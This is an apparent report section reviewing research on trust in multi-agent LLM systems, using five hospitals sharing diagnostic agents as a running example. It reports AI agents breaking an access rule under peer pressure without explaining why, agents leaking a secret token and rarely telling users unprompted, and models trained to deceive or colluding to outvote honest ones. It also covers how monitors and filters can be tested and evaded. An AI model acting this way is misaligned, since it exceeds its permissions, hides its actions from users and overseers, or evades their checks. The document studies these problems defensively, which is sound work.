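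Under this rule, a forecaster's expected pay is highest when the forecast matches its real belief. If the peer is honest, an agent that has seen signs of the disease puts the probability at 38%, and only an honest report records that forecast. Its expected pay is −0.67 for an honest report and −0.74 for a false one (the operator can add a constant to make the payments positive). Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to change strategy.

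Always reporting "no disease", whatever the agent sees, is also an equilibrium. If every other agent does this, an agent scores −0.49 for reporting the disease and −0.24 for reporting "no disease". Agents score higher in this equilibrium than in the honest one, where they average −0.56, so five hospitals could raise their scores by agreeing never to report the disease.

Later methods try to remove the temptation to hide a minority view. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. An agent with a minority view can therefore expect to score well by reporting it.

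Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

added up over all the peers and experts. If every agent always gives the same answer, an expert that knows this learns nothing from reading one of them, and the score falls to zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays any agent more.

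In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on ratings from a seven-billion-parameter judge. The method also picked out deceptive answers from models over 100 times the expert's size, whereas ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. A small expert can evidently detect that two answers are consistent even if it could not have produced either.

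The guarantee is weaker for five hospitals whose models start from different beliefs. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows for different beliefs, but with fairly mild values in its formula, it requires more than 600 participants and more than 600 experts. It does not cover smaller groups, though they may do well in practice (the training experiment had four participants). The theorems cover only agents that lie without colluding. Honest agents can also be wrong, and if four of them share a misconception, their answers will still predict one another very well.

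### Judge models

A group can also ask a language model to rate an answer directly. Outside judges repaired much of the damage in the attacks by Yang and colleagues, but their task was easy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models from nine companies in about 541,000 judgements and found that a judge's performance depends heavily on the material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on one benchmark and 20th on another. A good record on general conversation is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rate diagnoses.

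Some judges favour an answer because it appears first or second. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a judgement does not reveal this bias, because a judge can make the same biased choice every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-consistency but had position biases above 10 percentage points. A simple protection is to ask in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

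Raw agreement with human raters can also flatter a judge. Norman and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge and the human raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. That gap probably overstates the effect of luck. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the raw figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties.

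The evidence is mixed on whether an answer's length affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the two in any of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias varies between model families, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not suit another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found them even more sensitive to length than to position. It compared answers with wordier versions of the same content, which isolates the effect of length better than a correlation across ordinary answers. Padding is therefore probably a concern for a hospital that asks a judge to compare reports on scans.

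When a model judges other models, its own mistakes bias its grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If only one hospital's agent recognises a rare disease, a judge that doesn't recognise it will mark that agent's correct diagnosis as wrong.

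The group also has to decide who supplies the judge. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) studies a network in which no central party does, and the evaluators may themselves be biased or hostile. It estimates each evaluator's reliability from how far its scores deviate from the others', much as Dawid and Skene did for observers. But evaluators that share a bias will then confirm one another, as the three copied agents did.

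### Signals inside the receiving model

The last kind of evidence comes from inside a model that reads the message. (An agent can also state how confident it is, but a hostile one can always claim to be certain.) He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, propose the Attention Trust Score, which rates a message on six dimensions:

- factual accuracy: reliable evidence supports the message;
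- logical consistency: it does not contradict itself;
- relevance: it addresses the task;
- bias: it avoids prejudice and favouritism;
- clarity: it is unambiguous and concise;
- quality: its language is fluent and grammatical.

Attention heads are the components of a language model that set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. He and colleagues fed messages to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For each head, they took the geometric mean of the weights from the last token back to the message's tokens, then averaged the results across layers, which reduced each message to 32 numbers. They used these numbers to train six simple classifiers, one per dimension, on over 20,000 messages in which each bad message had exactly one kind of flaw. Each classifier outputs the probability that a new message has the corresponding flaw,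 and the system blocks the message if any of the six probabilities exceeds the threshold.

In tests with teams of agents under four kinds of attack, the system caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of clean ones. A language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. The false alarms matter if attacks are rare. If one message in 20 is malicious and a system catches 80% of the malicious messages and flags 8% of the clean ones, about two-thirds of the messages it flags will be clean.

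Blocking messages reduced the teams' errors during attacks but could add errors when there was no attack. On physics questions, an attack that rewrote one agent's instructions raised the error rate of a fully connected team from 39.6% to 68.3%, and the trust system brought it down to 47.9%. Without an attack, the system raised the same team's error rate from 39.6% to 42.6%. He et al. report an accuracy loss below 2% on tasks without an attack, but their results show errors rising by 4.1 percentage points in one setting.

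The method needs a model whose attention weights the operator can read, which rules out models available only through a company's servers, but it doesn't need access to the sender's model. Llama 3.1 8B also caught about 79% to 89% of the malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o, so a hospital could use a small open model to check messages from its partners' closed agents. However, a hostile partner could download the same open model and test its messages against a copy of the classifiers. He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the system but did not test any, and they consider it unrealistic that an attacker could see its scores.

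The classifier was weakest on factual accuracy. At its best threshold, it wrongly flagged 33% of messages without a factual error, compared with 10% or fewer on the other five dimensions. He et al. therefore send uncertain cases to an outside model that can search the web. Factual accuracy matters most for a diagnosis, because a wrong answer can still be relevant, consistent, unbiased, clear and well written. A web search can correct a false statement about a drug, but it is unlikely to establish what is wrong with a particular patient.

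## How does a record of outputs become a trust score?

A single judged output is weak evidence about the agent that produced it, because good agents sometimes make mistakes and poor ones are sometimes right by chance. A trust score combines many judgements into one number. It is useful mainly because outcomes arrive late. When the pathology reports on last winter's cases come back, it is too late to change those diagnoses, but the group can use the reports to decide how far to rely on each agent today.

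### Counting good and bad outcomes

The obvious score is the share of an agent's answers that turned out right. It works badly at the start, because after one case every agent scores either 0 or 1. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a better one for online marketplaces such as eBay. If an agent has $g$ good outcomes and $b$ bad ones, its score is

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

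A newcomer starts at 0.5. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 0.8, and a perfect record approaches 1 without reaching it.

The formula follows from assuming that an agent has a fixed but unknown probability $p$ of being right, and that every value of $p$ is equally plausible before any evidence. Given the evidence, the plausibility of each value is proportional to $p^g(1-p)^b$. This is a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. An agent that was right in one case out of two and another that was right in 100 out of 200 both score 0.5, but the standard deviation of the distribution is 0.22 for the first and 0.035 for the second. The hospitals should therefore store both counts as well as the score.

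Jøsang and Ismail also let some outcomes count more than others, so a missed cancer could count as ten bad outcomes and a missed wart as one. When agents rate each other, the system discounts ratings from agents with poor records. A single good rating counts as 0.63 of a rating if it comes from an agent with five good outcomes and no bad ones, 0.29 if the agent has three of each, and nothing if the agent is new. The discount assumes that an agent that diagnoses well also judges others well, which may be false.

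As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the beta model treats a participant's behaviour as unchanging. But hospitals update their models, and an update can make a good agent unreliable. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies both old counts by $\lambda$ before adding each new outcome. If an agent gets 100 cases right and a faulty update then makes it get every case wrong, its score drops below 0.5 after 101 errors without forgetting, but after only seven with $\lambda = 0.9$.

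A short memory makes the score noisier. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the two counts never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect record cannot score above 0.92. An agent that is right 70% of the time will outscore one that is right 90% of the time in roughly one comparison in 20, however long both have been in the group.

### From a score to a weight

The aggregator still has to use the scores to weight each agent's answer, and adding up the scores behind each answer works poorly. In the last section's example, the agents of hospitals A and B (90% accurate) answered "malignant" and those of C, D and E (60% accurate) answered "benign". The two answers tie at 1.8 (2 × 0.9 and 3 × 0.6), even though the odds were 24 to one that the lesion was malignant.

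If the agents err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weight is the logarithm of an agent's odds of being right,

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90%, 0.41 for 60% and zero for a coin toss. The totals are then 4.39 for "malignant" and 1.22 for "benign". An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts in favour of the other answer. A group would be wise to stop at zero, because an adversary that discovered its negative weight could do harm by telling the truth.

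### Dividing the credit for a joint result

Counting outcomes works if the group can check each agent's answer separately. But if five agents confer and return one diagnosis, the pathology report may settle only whether the joint diagnosis was right. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose a way to turn a result for the team into a score for each agent:

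1. Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5.
2. The agents answer a question, perhaps after exchanging messages, and the aggregator combines their answers using the scores as weights. It can convert each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), take the weighted average and return the answer closest to it. Alternatively, a coordinating language model reads the answers alongside the scores and writes the final answer.
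3. A judge gives the team a reward $r$ between −1 and 1.
4. The system gives each agent a share $c_i$ of the responsibility for the result. The shares add up to 1.
5. The system updates each agent's score:

$$\text{score}_i \leftarrow \text{score}_i \times (1 + \eta\, c_i\, r).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the scores change, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used 0.1. An agent that persuades all the others to accept a wrong answer has a large share of a bad result, so its score should fall the most.

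If the agents do not talk to one another, the system can calculate the shares as Shapley values, a concept from game theory. The idea is to let the agents join the team one at a time, record how much the reward changes when each arrives, and average over every possible order. Take three agents under a majority vote, with a reward of +1 for a right result, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or an empty team. Suppose A and B are right and C is wrong. There are six orders:

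- In two orders, A arrives first and raises the reward from 0 to 1.
- In one, A arrives second after B and changes nothing.
- In one, A arrives second after C and turns a wrong result into a tie, a gain of 1.
- In two, A arrives last and turns a tie into a right result, also a gain of 1.

A and B each have an average gain of 5/6, and C has an average gain of −2/3. The team's reward is +1, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the scores of A and B rise from 0.5 to 0.542, and C's falls to 0.467.

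Now suppose only A is right, while B and C share a wrong answer and win the vote. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and −5/6 each for B and C, and the reward is −1. If these values are used directly in the update formula, multiplying the negative reward by the negative Shapley values of B and C gives a positive number, so their scores rise to 0.542, while A's score falls to 0.467.

Dividing the Shapley values by their total would fix this and meet the requirement that shares add up to 1. Shapley values add up to the team's reward, which is −1 here, so the division gives −2/3 for A and 5/6 for each of the others, and the update then moves every score in the right direction. But the paper does not specify this step, or any other rescaling or limit, so a hospital that programmed the printed formula with raw Shapley values would reward agents for outvoting a correct one. A tie would need a separate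 rule, because the total is then zero.

Shapley values also take a lot of work to calculate. Five agents form 32 possible teams (counting the empty one), ten form 1,024, and each team's result has to be judged. If the agents talk to one another, the system would have to rerun the whole conversation for each team. In that case, Ebrahimi and colleagues ask a language model to read the transcript and assign the shares. The model must choose numbers between 0 and 1, so the double negative cannot occur.

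The examples in the paper still do not match the printed formula. In one, five agents received a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent with a share of 0.25 should have dropped from 0.4711 to about 0.459, but it dropped only to 0.4688. Agents with a share of 0.20 kept their scores almost exactly, and one with a share of 0.15 *rose* from 0.4593 to 0.4617. These figures closely fit a different rule, which compares each share with an equal one:

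$$\text{score}_i \leftarrow \text{score}_i \times \left(1 + \eta\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) r\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. Under this rule, an agent gains whenever the team fails and its share is below average. That would help honest agents in a team of saboteurs, since their scores would rise each time the others ignored them and got the answer wrong. It would also reward an agent that stays quiet in a team that often fails.

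The scores change slowly. If an agent is assigned 40% of the blame for every failure, this rule lowers its score by 2% each time, so it takes 26 failures for the score to fall from 0.5 to below 0.3.

### Surviving a hostile majority

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on teams of two honest agents and three adversarial ones told to introduce subtle errors without revealing that they were adversarial. All five ran on the same small model, and GPT-4o mini acted as judge. The agents exchanged answers either over six links drawn at random for each question or along a chain ordered by credibility. The table shows the team's accuracy in per cent, with the gain over the same kind of coordinator without access to the scores in brackets.

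| Model and links | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and statistics) | MATH | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral 7B, random | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
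| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (–) | 59.0 (+17) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

The scores helped in most settings, but the paper's claim of consistent gains of 6 to 30 points is too strong. One setting shows no gain and another shows a loss. The 51-point gain implies that the coordinator without scores succeeded on about 1% of the questions, which looks more like a malfunction than a result of the attackers' skill. When the agents did not communicate and the shares came from Shapley values, the gains in fully correct answers were smaller, at 2 to about 6 points on the three benchmarks with definite answers.

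Some of the hostile agents were also ineffective. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores even though three of the five voters were hostile. This can happen only if the hostile agents often voted for the right answer, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did find that honest agents sometimes persuaded them. In another test, on the mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. That accuracy is stable but low, since guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

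The method can survive a hostile majority only because someone outside the team knows more than the team does. Suppose three agents answer "benign" and two answer "malignant". The three could be honest and the two saboteurs, or the reverse, and no rule based only on the messages can distinguish these cases. If the hospitals based the reward on the majority's answer, three colluding agents would raise their own scores with every wrong diagnosis.

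In the experiments, the judge supplied the outside knowledge. For the MATH and GSM8K problems, it received a reference solution to compare with the team's answer. Performance depended heavily on the quality of the judge. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two shares for a team of five.

Even GPT-4o mini, judging answers to 50 programming problems, often gave full marks to programs that didn't work, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests to read. A single honest agent solved 32% of these problems before any discussion, but after discussion the team with credibility scores solved only 16% in the chain and 12% with random links. Software that ran the tests would probably have been a better judge than a model that read them.

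Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough to grade the team, the group might do better to give the judge the task. This objection is strong for exam questions but weaker for diagnoses, because a pathologist with a tissue sample can grade the agents using evidence they lacked, without being cleverer than they are. The credibility scores from those cases then apply to the agents' diagnoses of patients who have no tissue sample yet.

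### Who caused the error?

Blame is harder to assign when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose one hospital's agent reads a scan, a second summarises the reading, and a third makes a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the third agent may have reasoned correctly from a bad summary, either because the second left out a crucial detail or because the first reported a shadow that was not there.

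A judge that reads the transcript can easily blame the wrong agent. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, the right answer was B, but the team answered C. The judge gave an average share of the blame to an agent that had answered C throughout, so that agent kept its score, the highest in the team. The judge gave 40% of the blame to another agent, which had answered B for the first three exchanges before abandoning it.

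For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. They labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake, then tested how often automated methods could identify them. The best of their three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were also not accurate enough for practical use, though both are now old and newer models may do better.

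An accuracy of 53.5% is far too low to justify expelling a member after one failure. It could still support a trust score, because random errors average out over many cases. Suppose one agent in a team of five causes every failure, and the judge names it 53.5% of the time and spreads the remaining blame evenly. Each innocent agent then gets 11.6% of the blame, so the culprit's record worsens 4.6 times as fast as anyone else's. But if the judge has a systematic bias, such as a tendency to blame whichever agent wrote the final answer, more cases will only make the group more confident that the wrong member is at fault.

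Asking the agent that broke a rule may not reveal who influenced it. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a 2026 experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent had to write a financial report but was forbidden to open the folder containing a file it needed. To obey, it had to report that it was blocked. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had scripted. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent broke the rule less often, between 9% and 17% of the time, compared with 33% without any argument.

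Changes of mind had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, teammates first agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, without giving reasons or asking the agent to follow. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did, and 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations that followed at least one such reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation about 90% of the time, and otherwise cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied.

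The experiment covered one model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent would start out undecided. Check Point sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in the result. But the comparison between conditions is sound in principle, because only the number of reversals changed. The result suggests that an agent's own log can record all its actions accurately and still omit what caused them. Laurmaa therefore recommends keeping every message an agent received, in order.

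Agents may report what they did more reliably than why they did it. In a test by the firm AE Studio, reported in TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, coding agents gave away a secret token to join a forum in 43 cases. They told their users unprompted in only eight of those cases, but admitted it in all 43 when asked directly. A hospital investigating a bad diagnosis should therefore ask its partners' agents specific questions about their actions, and use other evidence to find the causes.

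Even a perfect record may not be enough to identify the cause of a single failure. In Laurmaa's experiment, the agent broke the rule 98% of the time with eight reversals and 44% of the time with none, so roughly 45% of the violations with eight reversals would probably have happened without them. Nothing in an individual run shows whether its violation was one of these.

Replaying the case is more informative. The group removes or replaces one message, runs the remaining agents again, and checks whether the result changes. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one replay is not enough. In an earlier version of the test, a single teammate's reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. Even if the group already knew the 33% figure, it would need more than a hundred replays to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. Replaying even one disputed diagnosis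 would also place a heavy burden on every hospital along the chain, since each would have to make its agent available again in the same version.

### Paying for measured improvement

Blame is easier to assign in joint training, because a coordinator can try out each participant's work separately. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system for training a language model with volunteers whom nobody has vetted. Each volunteer trains on some text and submits a proposed change to the model's weights. A validator, a program that checks these submissions, measures the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts a sample of text, before and after applying the change. If $w$ stands for the current weights and $\Delta_i$ for volunteer $i$'s change, the basic score is

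$$s_i = L(w) - L(w + \Delta_i),$$

where $L$ is the loss. A useful change lowers the loss and earns a positive score.

This comparison takes much less computation than a Shapley value. With five volunteers, the validator needs six measurements on a given sample rather than 32. But it tests each change on its own, so two identical changes both earn full credit, even if the second adds little to the first.

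*Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a later training run that used Gauntlet, explains the system's separate test for copying. Each volunteer receives its own portion of the data, and the validator compares how much the volunteer's change improves predictions on that portion and on other data. Honest training should help most with the text the volunteer trained on, so the volunteer gets a negative score if its change helps more with the other data. A volunteer that copied somebody else's change would have no advantage on its own portion, so it should fail about half the time.

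Testing every change on plenty of text would be slow, so the validator tests only some volunteers in each round, on small samples. To reduce the effect of luck on the scores, it feeds the results into OpenSkill, a rating system that ranks competitors from repeated contests. Like the beta score, this rating is a lasting record for each volunteer, but it measures performance relative to rivals. The validator also runs faster checks that each volunteer is online and working from the current version of the model. It combines all of this into a final score and uses only the top-scoring volunteers' changes in that round.

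Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and volunteers' scores determined their pay in digital tokens, which had real monetary value. The model was competitive with others of its size for the number of training steps. *Covenant-72B* describes using Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. These runs show that the scoring works in practice with strangers and real money, but a good model is not by itself evidence of how well the scoring would withstand a determined attack.

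A trust score based on measured improvement, such as a fall in loss on a public dataset, leaves less room for collusion than one based on participants' opinions of one another. *PoGO* (2025) criticises earlier designs for Bittensor, the network on which Gauntlet runs, because dishonest members could coordinate to inflate one another's ratings. This criticism comes from a paper proposing a rival system, but the problem was already familiar from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had built up good ratings partly by praising each other.

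The five hospitals could use the same method if they trained a model together, but they would have to agree on the validator's test data. Suppose most of that data comes from a hospital that treats adults. An update from a children's hospital might improve diagnoses for its own patients but raise the model's loss on the test data. The validator would then give a low score to the only member whose data could improve the model's diagnoses of children.

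## How many bad participants can a collaboration withstand?

Some rules for combining contributions guarantee a sound result if at most $f$ of the $n$ members are bad, even if nobody knows which ones. These rules don't need trust scores, which take many cases to build and can't rule out a wrong answer from a member with an excellent score. How large $f$ can be depends on whether a member can tell different peers different things, and on whether the peers can check what they are told.

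### Agreement without a trusted coordinator

Suppose the hospitals have no coordinator, and each must send the others information only it has, such as a laboratory result. Lamport and colleagues treat one sender at a time and require all honest receivers to settle on the same value. If the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

With three members, a single liar can prevent this. Hospital A tells B that a sample is malignant. C then tells B that it heard "benign" from A. Either C is lying about A's message or A sent two versions, and B receives the same two messages in both cases. If C is the liar, A is honest and B has to accept "malignant". B can't tell the cases apart, so it also has to accept A's word when A is the liar. The same reasoning forces C to accept whatever A told it. When A is the liar, B therefore settles on "malignant" and C on "benign". (Lamport and colleagues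 warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.)

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method allowed six members to withstand two liars. Three members could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so three members could withstand one liar, which is impossible. The argument works for any group of up to $3f$ members, so withstanding $f$ liars takes

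$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

Five hospitals can withstand one liar, and they would need two more members to withstand two.

Four members, A, B, C and D, can withstand one liar. A sends its result to B, C and D, who pass on what they received to one another, and each takes the majority of its three versions. If D lies, B still has two true versions. If A lies and sends out three different results, B, C and D all end up with the same three versions and can fall back on the same default. With more liars, the members also have to relay the relayed messages. Seven members with two liars need up to 156 messages (6 + 30 + 120) to pass on a single result, although they can bundle some of them. Approximate agreement requires just as many members, since the same bound applies to generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

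Digital signatures remove the one-third limit. If every message carries a signature that others can check but not forge, C can't misquote A. If A signs "malignant" for B and "benign" for C, B and C can swap copies, see that A signed both, and apply the same default. The honest members can then agree with any number of liars present, as long as their messages have a route that doesn't pass through a liar.

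Signatures can also prove afterwards that a group agreed. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a joint result carry the signatures of $2f+1$ different agents, where $f$ is the number of possible liars. A group of four with one possible liar therefore needs three signatures. Two conflicting results cannot both get three, because any two sets of three members share at least two, and at least one of those two is honest and would refuse to sign both results.

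But the value they agree on can still be wrong. If A's laboratory mixes up two samples, or A's agent tells everyone the same lie, the method only ensures that the others all use the same wrong result. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources for important inputs. For example, the hospitals could each test the sample and take a vote. Signatures would let the honest hospitals agree on the list of votes even if three of the five were lying, but the three liars would then outvote the two honest hospitals.

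### Combining numbers

Once every member holds the same list of values, or has sent its value to a coordinator they all trust, the members or the coordinator must combine the values. Suppose the five agents measure a nodule on the same scan and report diameters of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 centimetres. The mean is 20.8. The median, the middle value in order of size, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03.

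The fifth agent can move the mean to any value. The other four values add up to 4.0, so it can produce a mean of 2.0 by reporting 6.0, which is less obviously wrong than 100. In this example, it can't move the median, and it can move the trimmed mean only between 0.97 and 1.03.

If a second agent also changes its report from 1.0 to 100, the median rises only to 1.1, but the trimmed mean jumps to 34.0 because one of the two false values remains. Dropping two values from each end would solve this and leave only the median. With three false values of 100, the median is also 100. Both rules can therefore withstand any minority if the group trims enough. With a trusted coordinator, the five hospitals could withstand two bad members instead of one, because nobody could send different versions to different peers.

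A bad member can still report 1.1 every time and bias the result slightly. Trimming also removes honest members whose values are unusual for a good reason.

A change to a model's weights is harder to sort, because it is a list of millions or even billions of numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of such updates can withstand even one Byzantine member. The reason is the one that defeats the mean: an attacker that knows the other updates can work out what to send to get any total it wants. They proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the exact form. The aggregator scores each update $g_i$ by adding up its squared distances to the set $N_i$ of its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

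$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

and uses the update with the lowest score. With five members and one possible attacker, each update has two neighbours. Applied to the nodule, the rule gives each report of 1.0 a score of 0.01, the reports of 0.9 and 1.1 a score of 0.02, and the report of 100 a score of about 19,600. Krum returns 1.0.

Krum was designed for groups of at least $2f+3$ members, where $f$ is the number of attackers, so a group needs seven members to withstand two attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly adapted version whenever the attackers are a minority. Honest updates also have to resemble one another. For five members and one attacker, the original guarantee requires the variance of honest updates to be less than one-eighteenth of the squared length of their expected value, which hospitals with very different patients might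 not achieve. In a group of five hospitals, Krum also discards four hospitals' updates in every round.

### Filters around language models

These rules assume that honest members carry out the method exactly, but an agent prompted to reach agreement may not. In the number game by Berdoz and colleagues, saboteurs usually prevented agreement even though they could not send different messages to different peers, which is the ability that makes the one-third bound necessary. Without any saboteurs, valid agreement fell from 46.6% of runs in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

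In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried to fix this with ordinary code. They had 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, while some attackers pushed towards the top of the range and others towards the bottom. With 15 honest members, the one-third bound allows up to seven attackers. The honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no attackers, one of ten with two and three of ten with four. They then added a filter that removed the lowest and highest proposals before the agents saw the list, deleting as many from each end as there were attackers. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with two attackers and all ten with four.

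Ten runs are too few to compare the unfiltered percentages with one another, but the filter's effect is clear. The filter also worked without knowing the number of attackers: when it always removed six proposals from each end, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four attackers. A group can therefore set $f$ to an upper limit on the number of attackers, at least in a game where it makes no difference which number wins. Anand and Pappas did not test a limit below the actual number of attackers.

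*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, because such agents behave randomly and because the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The experiment makes this conclusion look too strong. The theory already allows bad members to behave in any way, including randomly. Randomness in honest members is a real problem, but the filter evidently reduced it. A growing number of attackers is harder to deal with, since the group has to set $f$ in advance.

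The filter kept working with more attackers than the one-third bound allows. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the worst possible attacker. The attackers in the experiment weren't told about the filter and proposed extreme values, which it is designed to delete. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range. The filter may therefore have withstood so many attackers mainly because they were easy to detect.

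### Six bad agents out of seven?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), can withstand six bad agents out of seven. It gives more weight to confident agents and measures confidence in one of two ways.

With the simpler probe, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The other probe uses the model's internal activity. At a chosen layer, 4,096 numbers represent each word or word piece. The probe averages these over the whole answer and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A small classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, then estimates whether the answer is right. On mathematics problems, the best classifiers were correct about 85% of the time.

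The agents use these figures twice. First, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Then the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.9 can therefore outvote six with 0.8. This is how a single honest agent can prevail over six bad ones, but it also allows a single confident liar to prevail over six honest agents.

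Zheng and colleagues used a weaker model for the six "Byzantine" agents than for the honest one. For stated confidence, the weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger was GPT-4o mini. For the internal probe, both were versions of Llama with eight billion parameters. The weaker models received the same instructions as the stronger ones and presumably did their best, so the test didn't include any liars. For each dataset, Zheng and colleagues selected ten questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one badly.

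When the agents stated their confidence and every agent was linked to every other, the group answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly. But the seven agents already averaged 70% accuracy before they exchanged anything. Even if the honest agent answered every question correctly, the six supposedly Byzantine agents must have been right 65% of the time, which is more often than most saboteurs would be. On ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous (such as how to kill someone in a video game), the same method was right only 30% of the time.

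The internal probe scored 100% on every dataset and in every network, even when 14 of the 15 agents were weaker. In the groups of seven, the agents' average starting accuracy was always 14.29%, or one in seven, as expected if the stronger model was right and all six weaker ones were wrong on every question. On questions chosen this way, a rule that always trusted the stronger model would also score 100%, even if it could not recognise a right answer.

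The results on common-sense questions give some reason to suspect that this happened. The probes for that dataset were much weaker. Even the most accurate probe for each model had only about a 70% chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one. At that rate, ten correct choices in a row would happen about 3% of the time. A general tendency to give the stronger model higher scores would explain the perfect result better, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test for one.

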